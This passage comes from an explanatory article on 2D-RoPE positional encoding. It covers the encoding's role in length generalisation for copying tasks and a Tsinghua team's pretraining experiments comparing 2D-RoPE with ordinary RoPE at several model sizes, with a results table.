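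2D-RoPE depends on line breaks to generalise to longer sequences. Replacing the line break between source and copy with another symbol, `*`, turned the whole sequence into a single row. The encoding then behaved much like ordinary RoPE, and nearly all the length generalisation disappeared.

The experiments use strings that fit on one line, and line breaks in the copied text raise a different problem. In a copy of a ten-line program, the source of each token is in the correct column but about ten rows up, so the model again needs a distance that depends on the length of the text, although ten rows are easier to handle than a thousand tokens. The column step also depends on how many tokens precede the string on each line, so it stays fixed only if the wording of the prompt does.

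A variant called Auto-2D-RoPE learns the coordinates. In each layer, a linear function of each token's vector produces two numbers that determine how the position changes at that token. The model can learn to move one column along after an ordinary symbol and to start a new row after a separator. With `*` as the separator, Auto-2D-RoPE still copied strings longer than those in training. The team leave its use in large-scale pretraining to later work.

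### Does it help beyond copying?

An encoding designed for a task should do well on that task, so its success is weak evidence that it makes a better language model. This objection still applies to value–output rotation, which relies on markers that show where the source and the copy begin. Ordinary text seldom has such markers, and rotating the values could interfere with the meaning they carry. Guo and colleagues note that they have not tested their prime periods on tasks that depend on meaning or in combination with RoPE. However, they cite a 2026 study that combined value rotation with RoPE in language models, so the idea has been used beyond copying tasks.

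The Tsinghua team have better evidence because they pretrained language models with 2D-RoPE. They used the architecture of Qwen3, an open model family, at sizes of 350 million, 730 million and 1.4 billion weights. At each size, they trained versions that differ only in positional encoding: RoPE, 2D-RoPE and a hybrid that alternates the two between layers. They trained most models on about 20 tokens of web text per weight, but trained one extra 730-million-weight model with each encoding on 100 billion tokens. They then fine-tuned every model on 200,000 copying examples with strings of up to about 1,000 symbols.

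The table shows copying accuracy on the same kind of uneven binary strings at increasing lengths. The language score, measured after fine-tuning, is the average of eight standard tests, including common-sense questions and predicting the last word of a passage.

| Weights | Pretraining tokens | Encoding | Language score | 1K | 2K | 4K | 8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 350M | 7B | RoPE | 41.4 | 97.2% | 14.8% | 0% | 0% |
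| 350M | 7B | 2D-RoPE | 40.4 | 97.4% | 69.2% | 33.4% | 2.4% |
| 730M | 15B | RoPE | 44.0 | 97.0% | 11.0% | 0% | 0% |
| 730M | 15B | 2D-RoPE | 45.2 | 99.4% | 74.6% | 12.8% | 0% |
| 1.4B | 28B | RoPE | 45.9 | 99.6% | 26.8% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.4B | 28B | 2D-RoPE | 46.8 | 100% | 100% | 92.0% | 61.8% |
| 730M | 100B | RoPE | 46.0 | 99.6% | 29.2% | 0% | 0% |
| 730M | 100B | 2D-RoPE | 46.2 | 100% | 96.3% | 72.8% | 15.8% |

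The copying advantage is clear at every size, though these larger models fall well short of the hundredfold generalisation of the small ones. The hybrid, which is not in the table, did no worse on the language tests but mostly scored between the other two on copying. The team also tested nested strings, but the paper gives two conflicting sets of scores. The 1.4-billion-weight 2D-RoPE model scores 87.3% at the greatest length in one table and 1.8% in another. 2D-RoPE beats RoPE in both sets, but the size of its lead is uncertain.

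2D-RoPE does not seem to seriously harm language performance. The RoPE and 2D-RoPE models trained on 100 billion tokens were also close on next-token prediction. 2D-RoPE had a slightly lower loss on the training text (2.494 against 2.508) and a slightly higher loss on a different corpus (2.388 against 2.381), where the difference in perplexity was less than 1%.

Small gains on the language tests mean little. With a lower learning rate in fine-tuning, RoPE led 2D-RoPE by 46.9 to 46.3 among models trained on 100 billion tokens. Several of the eight tests also barely measure what models of this size can do. The models scored between 23% and 27% on MMLU, a set of exam questions with four options, where guessing would give about 25%.

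The fine-tuning rate matters more for its effect on general language ability. At the highest rate tested, the 1.4-billion-weight 2D-RoPE model copied 99% of the longest strings and kept a language score of 45.9. The RoPE model of the same size still copied nothing at 4,000 symbols, and its language score fell to 36.8.

The pretraining runs therefore show that an encoding suited to copying need not make a poor language model, at least up to 1.4 billion weights. They do not show that 2D-RoPE helps with much besides copying. The closest thing to a practical test was rewriting sensor readings as a Python list. After fine-tuning, the 350-million-weight 2D-RoPE model handled lists three times as long as those in training, while the RoPE model managed little beyond the training range. But this too is a form of copying on a single line, and all the reported copying scores come from models trained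 on the task. Testing copying straight after pretraining would show whether ordinary text, with its lists, tables and code, is enough to teach a model to use the columns.
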